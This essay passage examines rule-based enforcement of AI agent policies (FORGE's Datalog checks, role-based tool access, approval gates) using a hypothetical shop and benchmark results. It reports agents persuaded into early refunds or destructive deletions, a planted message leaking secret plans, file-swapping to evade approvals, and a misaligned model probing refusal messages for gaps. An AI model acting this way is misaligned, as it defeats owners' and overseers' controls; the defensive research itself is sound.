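The strongest evidence is for the reviewer's need for facts. PolicyGuard's verifier failed on every action task when it could not see the conversation, and the bank's agents made mistakes when reports left things out. The forged minutes show that a report can also pass on a false claim unchanged. A reviewer that relies on the agent's account is exposed to both omissions and false claims. Even PolicyGuard's verifier accepted an agent's word that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 charge, and the airline's booking system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low.

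Explicit criteria probably help as well. Adding the checklist to the bare policy raised scores by 10, 4 and 10 points on the three models, though only GPT-5.4's gain was clearly more than chance. The checklists also need checking. When Kang and colleagues compared theirs with the airline's policy, they found one requirement missing and a baggage allowance of three where the policy gives four. Even correct criteria can't cover what their author didn't foresee, so a reviewer with a perfect checklist for refunds would have had nothing to apply to the onion contract.

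A narrow task is the least tested of these features. The CEO had to both increase sales and refuse favours, and pleasing a customer can look like good business. The verifier had no sales target. Anthropic reports that another new agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, worked out better than the CEO, and it credits the clear division between that agent's job and the shopkeeper's. This fits the idea that a narrow task helps, but the merchandise agent wasn't reviewing another agent.

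A second model needs facts from the conversation, but reading it exposes the model to persuasion, because the customer's pleading and consent arrive in the same messages. Auto mode's reviewer partly avoids this problem by reading the user's messages but not the agent's prose. PolicyGuard's verifier reads everything but treats a customer's claim as unproven until a lookup confirms it. Its results suggest that not taking part in the conversation may matter more than not reading it. The supervisor test shows that not taking part protects the second model only partly.

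If the invented shop gave its reviewer a list of the customer's claims instead of the forty messages, it would create the kind of handover Li and Wang studied. The list should therefore have fixed fields, such as one for the customer's exact words of agreement. Li and Wang suggest structured handovers as a remedy but don't test them.

PolicyGuard also checks only actions that would change a record, so it doesn't stop an agent from promising a customer a refund.

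## Can values be enforced by rules outside the model?

PolicyGuard's verifier is itself a language model, so a customer's messages can sway it. A fixed policy check is ordinary code, so pleading has no effect on it. But someone must first turn the value into a condition that code can test, which is much easier for some of the shop's rules than for others.

### From a written rule to a decision

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system of this kind called FORGE. Its policies are written in Datalog, a database query language whose rules all have the form "this holds if all of those hold". The shop's receipt rule could become:

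```
Deny(a) :- is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
           tool_arg(a, "amount") > 100,
           not ReceiptOnFile(tool_arg(a, "order_id")).
```

The commas mean "and". The rule blocks action a if the action calls the refund tool, the amount is over $100, and the shop has no receipt on file for that order.

When the agent tries to call a tool, FORGE holds the call and collects the relevant facts. These include the tool's inputs, the verified identity of whoever the agent is acting for, and any earlier messages and tool results that may have influenced the call. If Dₐ stands for these facts and P for the policy, a Datalog engine works out everything that follows from the two together:

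E = Eval(P, Dₐ)

FORGE blocks the call if E contains Deny(a). If E contains Allow(a) but not Deny(a), the call runs. If E contains neither, FORGE applies the operator's chosen default. A blocked agent gets a message explaining the problem and can try again.

Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. This makes the receipt rule cautious, because a missing record blocks the refund. But a rule against emailing customer data lets a file go out if nobody has labelled it as customer data.

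Writing the rules takes most of the judgement. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) uses a model to split policy text for in-car assistants into single-condition rules and sort them into types such as prohibitions, confirmations and disclosures. Palumbo and colleagues also allow a model to translate a written policy into Datalog, but they warn that it may omit a clause or add one that the text doesn't support. They therefore check that some formal rule covers each written requirement and that each formal rule has a basis in the text. The code above names only the refund tool, so the shop's agent could still give $180 in store credit without a receipt. Only the owner can say whether "refund" was meant to include store credit.

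Some systems that start from written rules still need a model to apply them. *NOMOS* (2026) gives ShieldAgent and GuardAgent as examples, and *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns a policy into questions about one fact each, which an independent reviewer answers. These systems are closer to PolicyGuard's verifier than to a fixed policy check.

### Effects on customer service

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the benchmark used for PolicyGuard. They translated each company's policy into several dozen rules. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then attempted every task four times with FORGE and four times without it. The agents had the written policy in both cases.

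| Tasks | Success in single runs | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 74.7% → 81.5% | 58.0% → 67.3% |
| Retail (114) | 86.3% → 87.4% | 71.9% → 74.6% |

*Averages over three models, without → with FORGE, from Palumbo and colleagues.*

GPT-5.2 improved most on the airline tasks, from 63% to 77.5% in single runs. About 13 of those 14.5 points came from the 19 tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, so most of the gain is probably real. Gemini's score fell slightly, but this looks like chance, since the fall occurred on the 48 of its 50 tasks where FORGE blocked nothing.

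FORGE blocked something in 68 of the 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of them. The success rates miss some rule-breaking because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database. In the retail runs without FORGE, agents looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity in 17 runs, and 13 of these received full marks.

With 32 agents running at once, the check took a median of 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor, or 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. By contrast, PolicyGuard's verifier typically added many seconds to a task.

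Some of the simulated customers press for exceptions. One keeps asking to cancel a trip because of a social event, which the policy doesn't accept as a reason. Repeated requests have no effect on FORGE's rules, but the rules allow the cancellation if the ticket is in business class, the customer booked within the past 24 hours or the airline cancelled the flight. So a fixed check can allow for good reasons that its author foresaw. It can also accept a false reason, because the rules rely on what the customer says. A customer whose travel insurance covers cancellation for illness could falsely claim to be ill.

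### Telling an agent the procedure and enforcing it

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether agents follow a given procedure and what happens when code enforces it. In the paper's scenario, a customer has had a service outage. Company policy requires the agent to confirm what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and, if the customer declines, offer a 50% service credit. The agent may refund up to $500 only after the customer has declined both offers.

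In the pressure test, the customer turns down the extension and demands a refund. A further test continues until a refund becomes valid. Six models ran each test five times in each setup.

| Setup | Followed the procedure under pressure | Refunded too early, no check | Refunded too early, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 20 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Specialist agents under a coordinator | 9 of 30 | 18 of 30 | not tested |
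| One agent that loads tools by role | 19 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

*From Stettler and colleagues. The first column of results comes from the pressure test and the other two from the further test.*

Every agent in the pressure test had retrieved the procedure, yet only 48 of the 90 runs followed it in full. Most failures were omissions. Agents often failed to record an offer of the service credit, but they paid out too early in just five runs.

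The check prevented every early refund in the further test, but the agents didn't always complete the task after a refusal. In the role-based setup, the check intervened in 12 runs, and the agent went on to make a valid refund in 8 of them. Overall success in that setup fell from 25 of 30 runs without the check to 24 with it. For the agent with every tool, success rose from 20 to 27. With so few runs, neither change is conclusive.

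A check also enforces only the rules written into it. In another test, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund from an agent whose limit was $500. The agent was supposed to pay nothing and refer the request to someone else. No refund above $500 went through in 60 runs, but in nine of them the agent paid a $500 refund the customer hadn't asked for, which broke the procedure without exceeding the limit.

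Removing a tool leaves less room for error. When a user claimed that a manager had verbally approved deleting some accounts, agents with access to every tool carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 runs. Agents whose role excluded the administrator's tools never did. Stettler and colleagues work for the company that sells this role-based system, and they tested a simulation of its access controls. The zeros therefore show what the rules guarantee if the software applies them correctly, but are little evidence of how reliable the product is.

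### A gate among four roles

Jing places a fixed policy check inside a longer chain with four roles:

- The **planner** is the agent's side of the system and drafts actions.
- The **policy gate** allows an action, denies it or asks a human. If nobody answers in time, the gate counts this as a refusal.
- The **executor** runs only what the gate has approved, after checking the approval again.
- The **auditor** reviews the log on a schedule.

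Each approval applies to the exact contents of one file or command and works only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were needed. In an earlier version, an agent could get a harmless file approved and then change its contents. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
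| Gate that matches text patterns | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

*From Jing, based on 117 attacks and 54 legitimate tasks.*

The operating-system sandbox accounts for the final decrease in successful attacks and for all the refused work. The refusals happened partly because the gate allowed the agent to write to a temporary area that the sandbox had closed, so an approved task could still fail.

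This is probably a worthwhile tradeoff for an agent that can delete files. With only an instruction to seek approval, Claude Opus 5 held up 3.3% of legitimate tasks but let 89.8% of disguised attacks through. Jing used a smaller sample for that test, so the comparison is rough.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. In a real run of 66 attacks, five took effect (7.6%), but they weren't the five that the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file on another disk volume, where the sandbox didn't restrict deletion. The implementation has only 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, far less code than the operating system that Anderson thought too large to check. Jing still found four defects in it, all by running tests rather than by reviewing the design.

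### The shop's three rules

The receipt rule is easy to write as code, and it would block the $180 refund at the fortieth message just as it would at the first. But as written, it would allow two $90 refunds on the same order, so the code should add up all of an order's refunds. Palumbo and colleagues use a running total like this to stop a coding agent from making further edits once 1,000 lines have gone unscanned. The agent also mustn't be able to mark a receipt as received, or a customer could talk it into doing that instead.

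The records rule is harder to enforce because the shop has to email customers about their orders and give couriers tracking numbers, so it can't keep customer records inside the company by blocking all outside email. The check must instead take into account who will receive an email and where its contents came from. CaMeL tracks the source of each piece of data. FORGE tracks messages and tool results, and treats everything a model writes as depending on everything it has read.

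Palumbo and colleagues tested such tracking on an agent whose files included secret merger plans. When the agent had only an instruction not to leak the plans, a planted message got it to email them to an outsider in all five runs. A rule against sending outside email once the agent had read both untrusted text and secret data prevented the leak every time. At the shop, the same rule would stop the agent from sending a customer a refund confirmation after it had read that customer's invoice and order record.

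The owner could allow email to the address on the customer's account only if the agent had read no other customer's records. For late parcels, the agent could have a tool that takes only an order number and sends the courier a standard enquiry with the tracking number, so the agent could not include past orders or payment details.

The rule to tell customers the truth about delays is hard to write as code because it concerns what the agent says and what it knows. A check on tool calls doesn't normally cover the agent's replies. When Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE against prompt injection, the few attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final text, which FORGE didn't check.

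The shop could make the agent send replies through a tool, and have code compare any delivery date with the courier's record. But suppose the record still shows Thursday, while the agent's context window contains a warehouse note that the van has broken down. The check would pass a reply promising Thursday, although the agent has good reason to think it false, and would reject the truthful reply, "probably not before Monday". The agent could also mislead the customer without giving a date, for example by writing that the parcel is "being processed" when it knows the parcel is lost.

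A rule can call a model to make judgements like these. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' examples, an assistant tells a manager when an employee is free. A model reads each draft answer, and the rule blocks any draft that reveals why the employee is busy, such as a medical appointment. They describe this kind of check as inherently probabilistic. For the shop, a model that compared replies with the delivery records and the warehouse's notes would probably catch many false promises. But it would miss some, so the honesty rule would lose the certainty that makes fixed checks attractive.

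### When a customer has a good reason

Suppose a woman writes that her husband bought a $180 coffee machine a week before he died. She has no use for it and can't find the receipt. She asks politely, once, for a refund and offers to send the death certificate. A good clerk would want to help her, and the owner would probably agree. The fixed check rejects her request, as it does the one from the customer with the burned receipt, because no rule covers death certificates.

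The receipt rule is meant to stop people claiming money they aren't owed, so refunding her wouldn't defeat its purpose if her account is true. An agent that understood the purpose could recognise this, but the code can only check for a receipt. The objection is much more serious when lives are at stake. In the emergency queue that Menon and colleagues simulated, a fixed check would have kept insured patients at the front regardless of how many others were dying.

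Her message is difficult to judge because it resembles the story about the kitchen fire. Both describe a misfortune the shop can't see and appeal to kindness, and a dishonest customer could write either. Repetition and urgency don't make a reason any better, so a reviewer could set them aside by reading the claim once, in neutral words and a fresh context. Checking the reason against something outside the conversation, such as the death certificate, also helps. But an honest customer with no evidence will still be hard to distinguish from a good liar.

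The owner can write exceptions into the policy for good reasons they foresee. For instance, the check could accept a staff-verified death certificate instead of a receipt. No list of exceptions will be complete, and each new one gives dishonest customers something else to fake.

For everything else, the usual reply is to send exceptions to someone with authority to grant them, so the check can require a recorded approval. Palumbo and colleagues describe an agent that may share details of an unreleased product with a client only if a vice-president's approval appears in the system's own record. Nothing the agent writes can substitute for that approval. At the shop, a customer's claim that a manager had agreed by phone wouldn't count, and neither would forged minutes like those that fooled Project Vend's CEO agent. If each approval also worked only once, as in Jing's design, the one granted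 for the widow couldn't be reused for another customer's refund.

This reply seems right to me for most shops, but the cost isn't trivial.

Suppose the check refers 200 refund requests a month to staff, who spend ten minutes on each, or about 33 hours in total. If only 10 of the 200 deserve an exception, the shop uses more than three hours of staff time for each of those 10. At $20 an hour, that is about $67 to decide a $180 refund correctly.

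The check also burdens customers, since the widow has to wait and perhaps explain her loss to a second stranger. If the shop treated silence as refusal, as Jing's gate does, a request sent on a Saturday might fail only because nobody was working. Staff can also give in to the pleading that the check was meant to guard against. Jing says of people asked to approve an agent's requests that "humans are persuadable". But staff have some advantages over the agent, because they can phone the customer, examine a document and answer to the owner for the decision.

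### Which actions the check covers

For the actions it covers, a fixed check works equally well against a persuaded agent and a misaligned model. The receipt rule depends only on the amount, the order and the shop's records, so it blocks the $180 refund whether the agent felt sorry for the customer or wanted a good rating. The check also has no aims from training, so it can't share the agent's misalignment, as a model reviewing the agent might.

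Palumbo and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the check before it takes effect and the facts the check receives are accurate. FORGE can miss an action if, for example, the agent's code opens its own network connection instead of using a monitored tool. The guarantee also covers only the policy as written, so it doesn't help if that policy permits something harmful.

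The receipt rule would still let a misaligned model give customers who often leave ratings every refund under $100 they asked for. The owner could add a monthly limit per customer, but only if someone had noticed the pattern or anticipated it.

A persuaded agent may stumble on a gap like this while trying to please a customer, whereas a misaligned model might search for one. Messages explaining each refusal probably helped the airline agents recover in many of the 52 runs that succeeded after a block, but a misaligned model could use the same messages to learn which condition to work around.
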